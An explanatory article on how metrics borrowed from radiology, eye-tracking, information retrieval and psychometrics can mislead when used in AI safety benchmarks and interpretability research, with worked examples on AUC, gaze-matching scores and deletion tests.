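# Risks of Borrowing Evaluation Metrics from Other Fields for AI Safety Measurement

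## What assumptions are built into an evaluation metric?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number. Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) need metrics for two kinds of work. In safety evaluation, they test how a system behaves, such as whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime or whether an attacker can persuade it to help. In interpretability research, they study how the system works internally and score explanations of it, such as the claim that a certain group of components carries out a certain task.

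Many evaluation metrics come from other fields. Eye-tracking research supplied ways to compare maps of where people look. Precision and recall come from information retrieval, word-overlap scores from machine translation and summarisation, and agreement statistics and personality tests from psychology. A borrowed metric is a measure designed and tested in one field that other people then use to score something in another. The arithmetic still works in the new setting, but the result may no longer mean the same thing.

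### Scoring without an answer key

A score is easy to interpret when somebody knows the right answers. Safety researchers often don't, because people disagree about what counts as harm and no physical standard settles the matter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Only 38% tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The "right answer" was typically the verdict of an automated labeller or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs.

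Interpretability researchers have the same problem for a different reason. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so someone who proposes an explanation of the network has no design document to check it against.

Borrowing an established metric is sensible because inventing and defending a new one takes time, and readers would have nothing to compare a new score to. Other people have also already checked the mathematics behind an established metric.

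### Counting right and wrong answers

Most of the scores in later sections start from a table of four counts. Radiology offers a convenient example. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, used data from a single reader who rated brain scans of 109 patients on a five-step scale, from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Suppose the reader flags every scan with a rating of "probably abnormal" or higher:

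| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 44 true positives | 7 false negatives | 51 |
| Patient does not | 13 false positives | 45 true negatives | 58 |
| Total | 57 | 52 | 109 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 44/57, or 77%. Recall is the share of real cases that the reader flagged, here 44/51, or 86%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the reader wrongly flagged, here 13/58, or 22%. All three depend on how abnormal a scan must look before the reader flags it. If only "definitely abnormal" scans count as flagged, precision rises to 94% and the false positive rate falls to 3%, but recall falls to 65%.

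The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, known as AUC or AUROC, reduces the whole trade-off to one figure. Hanley and McNeil spelled out what that figure means in a study like this one. It is the chance that a random diseased patient gets a higher rating than a random healthy one, with ties counting half:

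AUC = P(diseased > healthy) + ½ P(diseased = healthy)

The sample contains 51 × 58 = 2,958 such pairs. The reader's ratings score 2,642 points across them, so the AUC is 2,642/2,958 = 0.893. Random ratings would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so any other numbers in the same order would give the same result.

### What a number can stand for

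The scan example concerns a fact about each patient, but safety researchers more often want to measure a construct, an attribute such as honesty or trustworthiness that nobody can observe directly. The usefulness of a score then depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the score stays when someone repeats the measurement or varies it in ways that should not matter. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the intended construct. When people or models supply the labels, researchers often report reliability using a chance-corrected agreement statistic, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much raters agree beyond what their labelling habits would produce by chance.

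A score can be consistent without measuring what it is meant to measure. A program that counts refusals by searching for the words "I cannot help" returns the same count on every run over the same transcripts, but it also counts responses that open with those words and then give the requested instructions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that evaluators of AI systems in use can measure a metric consistently and report it accurately, yet still fail to identify the capability they want to compare.

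Validity depends on the claim a test is used to support as well as on the test itself. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those results reasonably support the claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. They give much weaker support for the claim that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems reveal little about either. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. One useful kind of evidence is criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts a separately measured outcome that matters, such as behaviour in use. Validity can also have legal consequences, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, because the European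 Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for sorting models by systemic risk.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a measurement can lose its meaning with the example of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may return a value, but the arm has no pulse, and nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died. Even if the monitor is working, interpreting zero as death assumes that it is attached to a creature with a heart, and the display doesn't show whether that is true.

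### Five assumptions

Borrowed metrics rarely fail as obviously as in the robot arm example. A metric's score keeps its meaning in a new field only if the assumptions behind it still hold. Five often matter: what the reference answer means, the population used for calibration, the base rate, the consequences of errors, and what counts as a good score.

The meaning of any score that compares an output with a reference answer depends on what the reference represents. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found "accuracy" calculated with the same formula, correct answers over total answers, but applied to short factual answers in one benchmark, obedience to explicit rules in another, and labels from a content-moderation policy in a third. Scores also depend on the grader. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) surveys earlier work in which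 automated judges have overstated the success rate of attacks on models by a factor of three to four, depending on the model under attack.

Calibration ties a metric to a population. Psychologists choose and weight test questions by trying them on a sample from a defined group, which for one personality test that Sühr and colleagues discuss is English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. The scoring depends on how answers relate to traits in that group. A language model doesn't belong to the group, so before comparing its scores with theirs, researchers need to check for measurement invariance, which means that test items relate to the construct in the same way in every group compared. Ordinary machine-learning tests have a similar problem. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 195 conference papers that evaluated models. Of these,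 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 included test data from a different one. Good results on data like the training data are weak evidence of how a system will perform with users whose inputs differ from it.

The base rate is the share of cases in which the condition being tested for is present. In the scan data it is 47%, far higher than in most screening. If one patient in a hundred had the disease and the reader worked exactly as before, precision would fall from 77% to about 4%, while recall, the false positive rate and AUC would not change. Safety scores can mislead in a similar way. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so its performance on the two topics looks nearly equal. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests that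 got past refusal by how often each topic appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They estimated that roughly 1 in 100,000 of all queries would be a self-harm request that gets past refusal, compared with 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity.

Metrics also assign a weight to each kind of error, usually without anyone having chosen it. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad. So does F1, a kind of average of precision and recall, which stays the same if the two error counts are swapped. Missed cases have no effect on precision, and false alarms have none on recall. Hutchinson and colleagues class BLEU, a machine translation score, with precision, and ROUGE, a summarisation score, with recall. AUC sums over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would choose. None of these formulas distinguishes between a vision system that misses a pedestrian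 on the pavement and one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road, a difference that Hutchinson and colleagues point to. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, and only 36 distinguished levels of severity.

The last assumption concerns what counts as a good score. A reader needs to know what a worthless method would score, what the best possible method would score, and whether equal differences in score reflect equal differences in what is being measured. For example, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that only counts refusals of harmful requests. NESSiE, a benchmark in Solanke's catalogue, prevents this by counting a success only when the model withholds forbidden information and also gives out authorised information on a matching task. Uneven spacing between scores is harder to fix.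 Yu and colleagues note that a fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily mean that anyone's exposure to harm has halved, because researchers have rarely checked such scales against real outcomes.

### The travels of AUC

AUC has changed fields so often that its history is a fair test of these five points. The ROC curve dates from the Second World War. *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays* recounts that it was used then to assess how well radar operators could tell enemy aircraft from noise such as a flock of birds. Researchers in signal detection theory adopted it, and two of them, Green and Swets, showed that the area under the curve equals the chance that an observer given one signal and one sample of pure noise will pick out the signal. Lusted pointed out the ROC curve's promise for radiology in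 1960.

The success of these early transfers is the best argument for borrowing metrics. Green and Swets's proof requires no assumption about the shape of the score distributions, so it also applies to scans. Hanley and McNeil then linked the area under the ROC curve to the well-studied Wilcoxon statistic, which gave them a standard error (0.032 for the 109 patients) and a way to plan sample sizes. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) describes another success in food science, where ROC curves help researchers study how tasters tell similar products apart. In all of these settings, the question (for example, whether an aircraft was present) has a definite answer that does not depend on the observer's guess.

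Eye-tracking researchers build saliency maps, which estimate how likely people are to look at each part of an image. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compares eight metrics for these maps. Three were designed for the purpose, and five were adapted from other fields: AUC from signal detection, two measures from image matching and retrieval, one from information theory and one from statistics. To compute AUC, researchers treat the map as a classifier that sorts pixels into those that viewers looked at and those they did not.

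When AUC is used to score models of where people look in a picture, the negatives are poorly defined. Wilming, Betz and colleagues (2011), in *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection*, observed that strictly speaking there are no "non-fixated" points, since with a long enough recording someone might look anywhere. The two classes therefore overlap, and a score of 1 is out of reach. The lower bound also shifts, because people tend to look at the middle of a picture. On natural scenes, a map built from other viewers' gaze on *other* images, with no knowledge of the image in question, scored 0.729. A map built from other viewers' gaze on the same image scored 0.802. Nearly all the improvement a general model of gaze could hope to achieve on those scenes therefore lies within a range of 0.073. A score of 0.75, nominally halfway between chance and perfection, is here only slightly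 better than the score of a map that ignores the picture. Wilming and colleagues still recommended AUC because it copes with sparse data and needs no arbitrary settings, but they wanted researchers to report both bounds beside it.

Interpretability researchers also use AUC, and in 2023 they applied it to the search for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a neural network, made up of components and the connections (edges) between them, that carries out a particular task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) tested programs that search for circuits. It treated each edge as a yes-or-no classification and counted an edge as positive if it belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had published for that task.

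The reference answer was therefore an explanation from earlier research. Conmy and colleagues warned that the published circuits probably contained surplus edges and left out important ones, which limited what their experiments could establish. A program that found the true circuit where the humans had erred would score lower for it. *IBCircuit* (2026) still scored its method against "canonical" circuits from earlier papers on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model. The method did worse than Conmy and colleagues' program, ACDC, on a task about comparing numbers, and the paper suggested that the task's lack of one clearly defined output might be to blame. That may be right, but a flaw in the reference circuit could produce the same shortfall, and the score cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

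AUC also loses its freedom from arbitrary settings when it is borrowed for circuit finding. Some circuit-finding programs give every edge a score, so an evaluator can try every threshold, but ACDC produces a separate circuit for each of a handful of settings. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) compares all methods at the same ten levels of sparsity in its main results. When the researchers used every available threshold instead, ACDC rose to the highest median score, and a method called PGExplainer fell from just above the graph-learning method GCL to below it. Removing the step in which GCL passes information between neighbouring components lowered its median AUC by 0.020 under the first procedure and by 0.087 under the second. The researchers kept the ten-level version as their main result because it treats all methods alike. Over all thresholds, the ACDC curve has at most 16 points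 from its sweep, plus the two endpoints, while the other methods' curves have a point for every distinct edge score.

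## Does a match with human gaze show that an explanation of a model is right?

Researchers who explain image models sometimes judge their explanations by comparing them with recordings of where people looked in the same pictures. They compute a map of the regions that mattered to the model, compare it with a map of human gaze, and score the resemblance with metrics from eye-tracking research. The gaze recordings have no connection to the model, so a good score shows that the two maps are alike but not that the explanation is right. A model can reach its answer from parts of the picture that people hardly look at. The score also needs care as a measure of resemblance, because a blurry spot in the middle of the frame resembles human gaze surprisingly well.

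### From eye movements to a fixation map

An eye tracker records where a person's gaze falls on a screen, about 60 to 2,000 times a second depending on the device. The eyes move in quick jumps, with brief rests in between called fixations. In the MIT300 data that Bylinskii and colleagues used, 39 people looked at each of 300 photographs for two seconds. A person typically makes four to six fixations in that short a time.

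A few points don't show well where people tend to look, so researchers usually turn them into a fixation map by replacing each point with a small Gaussian blur and adding the blurs together. The usual width is one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in MIT300, which roughly matches the area a person sees sharply and allows for tracker error. Researchers choose this width, and their choice affects any score that compares whole maps.

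### What the scores count and what they ignore

Bylinskii and colleagues used an AUC variant called AUC-Judd. At each threshold, it compares the share of fixations that land on pixels above the threshold with the share of unfixated pixels above it. Like any AUC, it depends only on how the values rank, not on their size. Faint false predictions lower the score only slightly, because they are above only the lowest thresholds.

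Shuffled AUC changes the negatives. It compares the places where people looked in this picture with the places where people looked in other pictures.

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) does use the size of the values. It rescales the predicted map *P* to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the rescaled values at the *N* fixated pixels:

NSS = (1/N) Σ (Pᵢ − mean of P) / (standard deviation of P)

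A score of 1 means that fixations fell, on average, on pixels one standard deviation above the map's mean. Chance is 0, and there is no fixed maximum. False predictions lower the score by changing the map's mean and spread.

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the predicted map and the blurred fixation map *Q* across all pixels, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It penalises missed regions and false ones equally, so a low score doesn't show which kind of error caused it.

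None of the four scores depends on the order in which people looked at things. The scores also don't directly measure how far a prediction is from its target, so one that misses by slightly more than the width of the blur can score as badly as one on the far side of the picture.

### The pull of the centre

The central bias that raised the lower bound in Wilming and colleagues' AUC scores comes partly from photographers, who put the subject in the middle, and partly from viewers' own habits. Bylinskii and colleagues measured how far this carries a map that contains no information about the picture:

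| Map | AUC-Judd | Shuffled AUC | NSS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit with unlimited viewers | 0.92 | 0.81 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
| One viewer's gaze on the same picture | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.65 | 0.53 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Gaze map from a different picture | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On AUC-Judd, the blob scores within 0.02 of a person who looked at the picture. NSS and correlation separate the two more clearly, but the blob still scores well above zero on both.

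Shuffled AUC removes this advantage by taking its negatives from places where people usually look, which are mostly central. But if the most interesting thing in a picture is in the middle, a map that correctly predicts that people look there will score close to chance.

A second answer is to measure how much a model adds to a centre prior, a baseline map of where people look regardless of the picture. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, treated each map as a probability distribution over the location of a fixation. Information gain is then the average difference, at the fixated pixels, between the log probability under the model and under the baseline *B*:

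Information gain = (1/N) Σ (log₂ Pᵢ − log₂ Bᵢ)

If a model gives every fixated pixel four times the probability that a baseline does, it gains 2 bits per fixation over that baseline. On 463 photographs, the best available prediction, built from other viewers' gaze on the same picture, beat a uniform map by 2.1 bits per fixation. A baseline built from gaze on *other* pictures scored 0.89 bits, or 42% of that. The best model of the time scored 1.29 bits, which is 62% of the total but only 34% of the way from the baseline to the best available prediction. Many of the other models did worse than the baseline until the researchers added a centre bias to them.

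Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge later found another reason why scores disagree. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) separates the model, which gives the probability of a fixation at each point, from the map that a researcher submits for scoring. The best map for NSS is the probability density itself. For shuffled AUC it is the density divided by the centre bias, and for correlation it is roughly the density after blurring. No single map scores best on every metric, even when the researcher knows the true density. The researchers therefore derive a separate map for each metric from the same model.

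That solution works for models that predict fixations. A map of what mattered to an image classifier does not predict gaze, so there is no fixation density from which to derive the right map for each metric. An interpretability researcher who borrows these metrics therefore faces the same conflicts between scores but cannot resolve them this way.

### A centre prior against four captioning models

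Centre bias can matter just as much when the maps come from inside a neural network. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded where 49 students looked in 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. Twenty-two students described the whole scene (the Describe task), and the other 27 picked a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to (the Social task).

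The researchers then trained four captioning models on the same data. Each model has an encoder, which turns the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time. The researchers combined each of two encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with each of two decoders, an older recurrent network called an LSTM and a Transformer, the design most current language models use. For each word, the decoder assigns an attention weight to each of the 196 patches. The researchers averaged these weights over the caption to produce a map they could compare with human gaze.

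Christian and colleagues scored the maps with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values rather than the values themselves. They used the average correlation between two participants as the human ceiling. In the Describe task this was only 0.248, so the CNN-LSTM model's correlation of 0.222 counts as 89% of the ceiling. A map could score above this ceiling, because one person's gaze on one picture is sparse and noisy, and a smooth average over many people can predict an individual's gaze better than another individual's gaze can.

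The centre prior in this study was the average gaze map from the other 199 photographs. The researchers scored it like any other map, then used partial correlation to remove whatever it could account for and recalculated the ceiling in the same way. In the Describe task the results were:

| Map | Share of human ceiling | Share after controlling for the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Centre prior | 94% | −3% |
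| Molmo 7B-D (large pretrained model) | 94% | 89% |
| GBVS (contrast-based gaze predictor) | 92% | 21% |
| CNN-LSTM | 89% | 54% |
| ViT-LSTM | 83% | 63% |
| CNN-Transformer | 61% | 48% |
| ViT-Transformer | 48% | 36% |

Before the correction, a map that does not use the photograph scores higher than all four trained models. GBVS looks excellent before the correction and nearly worthless after it, because its maps are almost copies of the centre prior (correlation 0.93). Molmo has the same raw score as the centre prior but keeps almost all of it after the correction. The raw scores of these three maps are nearly equal, so they don't show which map depends on the photograph.

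How well the centre prior performs also depends on the task, so a centre baseline from one task can't be used for another. In the Social task, the prior reached only 74% of the ceiling, below both LSTM models, and CNN-LSTM kept 68% after the correction.

Rank correlation also does not measure how concentrated a map is. Human gaze in the Describe task was about as concentrated as attention spread evenly over 26 of the 196 patches. The equivalent figure for the two LSTM models, which had the best raw scores of the four, was about 195. Their weights were almost equal everywhere, but the score depends only on the order of the weights, which roughly matched the order for human gaze. The Transformer models were closer to people in concentration, at 91 to 148 patches across the two tasks, but scored worse. A nearly flat map would be of little use for explaining which patches a caption depended on.

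These problems don't undermine the work of Christian and colleagues, who ran the controls themselves in a cognitive-science study of which network designs distribute attention as people do. Their main finding, that LSTM decoders match gaze better than Transformer decoders, largely survived. It held on five other gaze metrics, including shuffled AUC. After the correction for centre bias, the LSTM still led in all four comparisons, though one lead was no longer statistically significant. The detailed ranking changed, with ViT-LSTM overtaking CNN-LSTM in the Describe task. The researchers also warn that their LSTM and Transformer decoders differ in size and depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

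### From something to predict to a standard of correctness

In all of this work, researchers want to predict gaze itself. If a model predicts that people will look at a face, a recording of them looking at a dog instead is enough to show that the model is wrong about people.

In interpretability research, a "saliency map" shows how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output. Scoring such a map against recorded human gaze uses the same arithmetic as scoring a prediction of gaze, but it treats the recording as the correct answer to a question about the network. If the map highlights a dog while people looked at a face, the score drops, even if the network did use the dog.

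In a 2020 paper about explanations of language-processing systems, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing or human-like an explanation looks, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computes. They argued that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of how good an explanation looks. A person who sees a sensible explanation may wrongly believe that the model has sensible reasons for its output. This mistake is especially serious in safety work, where people often look inside a model to find out whether its reasons are bad.

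A match with human gaze does not by itself show that an explanation is right, because the score depends both on whether the model uses the evidence that people look at and on whether the explanation map correctly reports what the model uses. The comparison is reasonable in that people look where the evidence is. A radiologist looks at the diseased part of a lung, so a map that highlights the same region suggests that the model has found the disease. However, a method that simply highlights conspicuous objects would produce a match for almost any model. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, since it might mean that the model relies on something strange, which is worth knowing, or that the explanation method is faulty.

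Christian and colleagues also scored a simple edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes abruptly. In the Describe task, it reached 80% of the human ceiling, or 66% after correction for centre bias. The corrected score was higher than that of any of the four captioning models' own attention maps. Yet an edge map can't be a faithful explanation of a captioning model, because it can be computed without the model. A closer match with human gaze therefore doesn't show that an explanation is right.

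### Gaze as validation

Researchers still use gaze as a reference for explanations. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) treat eye-tracking data as ground truth for explanation maps of three kinds of image classifier. They trained the classifiers on birds, chest X-rays and faces without gaze data, then compared the maps with recordings of human gaze. They state that resemblance to people doesn't by itself make a model and explanation method better, but they also conclude that freezing most of a pretrained network "improves interpretability" in medical imaging.

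The evidence for that conclusion is a rise in Jensen-Shannon similarity, which scores the overlap between two distributions from 0 to 1. On the X-rays, freezing a vision transformer raised the similarity between its maps and a radiologist's gaze maps from 0.48 to 0.65. But the correlation between them fell from 0.16 to −0.04, and the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. So even the claim that freezing makes the model's maps more like the radiologist's depends on the metric.

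Maps from a network called Vision Mamba had the highest similarity to gaze on the X-rays, 0.82, though the network was the least accurate of the individual classifiers, at 64%. The maps' correlation with gaze was about zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this combination as maps that mark the right places but don't show how strongly each place draws attention. The high similarity may instead reflect the metric, because even a map with no information can score far above zero. If gaze covers half of a picture evenly, a flat map scores 0.69 by the paper's formula, more than the frozen transformer's 0.65. The paper's results tables list only trained models, so they don't show what a flat map or an average gaze map would have scored on these X-rays.

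Stefani and colleagues also applied three explanation methods to the same network, ResNet-50. On the X-rays, Score-CAM had the highest similarity to gaze (0.74), followed by Ablation-CAM (0.64) and Grad-CAM (0.55). On the birds, the order was reversed, with Grad-CAM at 0.61, Ablation-CAM at 0.60 and Score-CAM at 0.57. Someone who chose a method by its gaze score would pick Score-CAM for the X-rays and Grad-CAM for the birds, and still wouldn't know which method describes the network correctly on either dataset.

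The face data show how such a choice could discard an accurate explanation. People who viewed the faces looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes. The maps for ResNet-50, which recognised 96% of expressions correctly, emphasised the mouth and cheeks. Stefani and colleagues suggest that the network relies heavily on the shape of the mouth. If so, the maps are right about the network, but their mismatch with human gaze would still lower their score. The viewers were also looking freely, not trying to recognise expressions, so their gaze doesn't establish which features people use for that task.

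### Training models to look where people look

If human gaze is the standard, an obvious next step is to train models to match it. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, adjusted the attention weights of a vision transformer to bring its attention maps closer to human fixation maps, which were approximated from mouse activity. The tuned model improved on all five gaze metrics and did better than a control model trained on fixation maps from the wrong pictures. This is a good control because the mismatched maps keep the general tendency to look towards the centre and lose only the link to each picture. Accuracy on standard image-recognition tests did not measurably change. Knights argues that the tuned model is more interpretable because psychological concepts that explain human gaze also apply to its attention.

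The training objective gives a reason for doubt. It has two equally weighted parts. One pulls the attention map towards the human map, and the other keeps the network's final summary of the picture close to what it was before. In effect, training rewards the network for giving the same answers with a more human-looking map. Attention weights are part of the computation, so the network may have changed which patches it uses. The map may also have become a worse guide to why the network gives those answers.

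Knights considers a related worry, that the model has merely absorbed the spatial pattern of human gaze, and replies that tuning changed the model's preference for large objects into a human-like preference for small ones. The reversal is real but small. The difference in attention between small and large objects went from −0.007 to +0.009, compared with +0.030 in people. This is evidence that attention moved in a human direction, but the experiments did not test whether the classification depends on the patches that the new maps highlight.

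Instead of gaze, *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses boxes that people drew around the relevant part of an image. During training, a model that reasons about images receives a reward equal to the share of its saliency that falls inside the box. The paper calls this share recall, but it is closer to precision because it is a fraction of what the saliency map flags. A map with all its weight on a single pixel inside the box would receive the maximum reward. *Saliency-R1* separately tests the faithfulness of its mapping technique by deleting and inserting parts of the input.

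### When resemblance is the goal

Gaze is a fair standard for claims about people. Software that crops thumbnails or compresses images has to identify the regions viewers care about, and Bylinskii and colleagues recommend different metrics for different uses of this kind, such as NSS when the relative importance of regions matters.

In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to predict where people would look in 33 scenes, some containing hazards such as traffic. Its predictions had an average AUC-Judd of 0.806 against recordings from ten viewers. Wang and Vallejo compare this with chance, 0.5, but that baseline is too low. The centre blob scored 0.78 on MIT300, and although scores from different sets of pictures aren't directly comparable, the prompt asked GPT-4o for a mild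 centre bias. The result also doesn't show that GPT-4o notices danger as people do, because the viewers had no instructions to look for risks and expected to choose the pictures they liked most and least.

Matching human gaze can also conflict with other aims, such as accuracy. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) collected 7,109 recordings of people reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded images. They used the recordings to train a model that writes out its reasoning and attaches image coordinates to each step. After the first stage of training, the model matched gaze most closely when its training examples had to account for every human fixation, at 1.04 bits per fixation above a uniform map, but its accuracy was only 56%. Using gaze as a loose guide gave 0.84 bits and 65%, and training without gaze gave 0.71 bits and 64%.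 The lower accuracy from copying every fixation fits the researchers' point that human eye movements partly reflect limits of memory and perception that the model doesn't share.

Sarch and colleagues use a uniform map as their baseline rather than a centre prior, so some of those bits could in principle come from general viewing habits. However, a control model trained on fixations from the wrong images scored only 0.01 bits, which suggests that the effect is small here. They also checked separately whether the coordinates landed on the objects mentioned in the written reasoning, and they state that their gaze score does not capture the model's internal attention.

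## Do deletion tests measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model?

Human gaze has no connection to the model, so interpretability researchers also use tests that query the model itself. A deletion test removes the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes. A large change is some evidence that the model used those parts. But the score also depends on what the researcher replaces the removed parts with, how the model combines its inputs, and how it reacts to damaged inputs unlike its training data. Researchers have proposed fixes for each of these problems, but most address only one.

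### From a map to a curve

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two scores, deletion and insertion, as an alternative to comparing saliency maps with human judgements. To compute the deletion score, a researcher replaces pixels with a constant colour, starting with the most important pixels in the saliency map. After each step, the researcher runs the network again and records the probability of the class it originally predicted. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A lower score is better, because the probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

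The deletion and insertion scores use different fills for practical reasons. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred picture because, on a plain canvas, the classifier might mistake an oval patch of restored pixels for a balloon. Starting from blur raised the scores of every method. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often work out a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion.

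### What the area means

A closely related score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in the model's output over all the removal steps:

AOPC = (1/N) Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

Here f(x) is the output for the intact input, f(xₖ) is the output after k removals, and N is the total number of removals. When the test removes the most important parts first, a higher score is better.

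Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give an example simple enough to work out by hand. A model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and adds them up with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights are therefore the correct importance values. Removing the inputs in the correct order gives this curve:

| Inputs removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
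| Drop from the start | | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The AOPC is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.75. A second model has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its correct explanation scores 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it relies mainly on one input.

Papers often call the area under a deletion or insertion curve "AUC", but it is not the area under an ROC curve. There are no positive and negative cases, so the figure is not the probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one, and 0.5 does not indicate chance performance. On both of these models, a random order scores 0.625 on average.

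The chance level, the average score of a random deletion order, depends on how inputs interact. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 if either of its first two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if either of the other two is. A random deletion order scores 0.42 on average, and the best possible order scores 0.60. If the model instead adds each amount only when both inputs in the pair are present, a random order averages 0.83 and the worst possible order scores 0.65. The worst explanation of this model would therefore score higher than the best explanation of the first.

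Edin and colleagues found similar differences between real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the best achievable AOPC was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They counted eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models.

Their fix, normalised AOPC, subtracts the lowest achievable score from the original score and divides the result by the range between the lowest and highest achievable scores. Both adding models then score 1. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, about 479 million for a text of 12 words, so for longer texts the researchers use a search that follows only the most promising orders. Normalising often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation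 methods within a model. Normalising does not make the altered inputs more natural, because the limits come from running the model on the same kind of damaged text.

### Images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had no correct maps to check these scores against, so they turned to psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Researchers in that field also cannot observe what they want to measure, but they can check whether their results are consistent. In the paper's analogy, the network is the person taking a set of tests, each explanation method is a test, and each image is a rater. If a metric captures a stable difference in quality between methods, the methods should rank in a similar order on most images. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement, and is 1 if the rankings are identical across images and about 0 if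 they are random.

The researchers trained one small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and it reached 86% accuracy. They compared four explanation methods (sensitivity analysis, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP) with an edge detector that ignores the network. On each of 10,000 test images, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. One score came from replacing the most relevant pixels first, where a large drop in the network's output is good, and another from replacing the least relevant first, where a small drop is good. They also tested a third score, the correlation between each pixel's importance and the effect of replacing that pixel alone.

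The alpha values, with 100 pixels replaced for the two AOPC scores, were:

| Score | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No value in the study exceeded 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Even 0.48 is inflated, because the edge detector consistently ranked low on that score across images, which raised the overall agreement.

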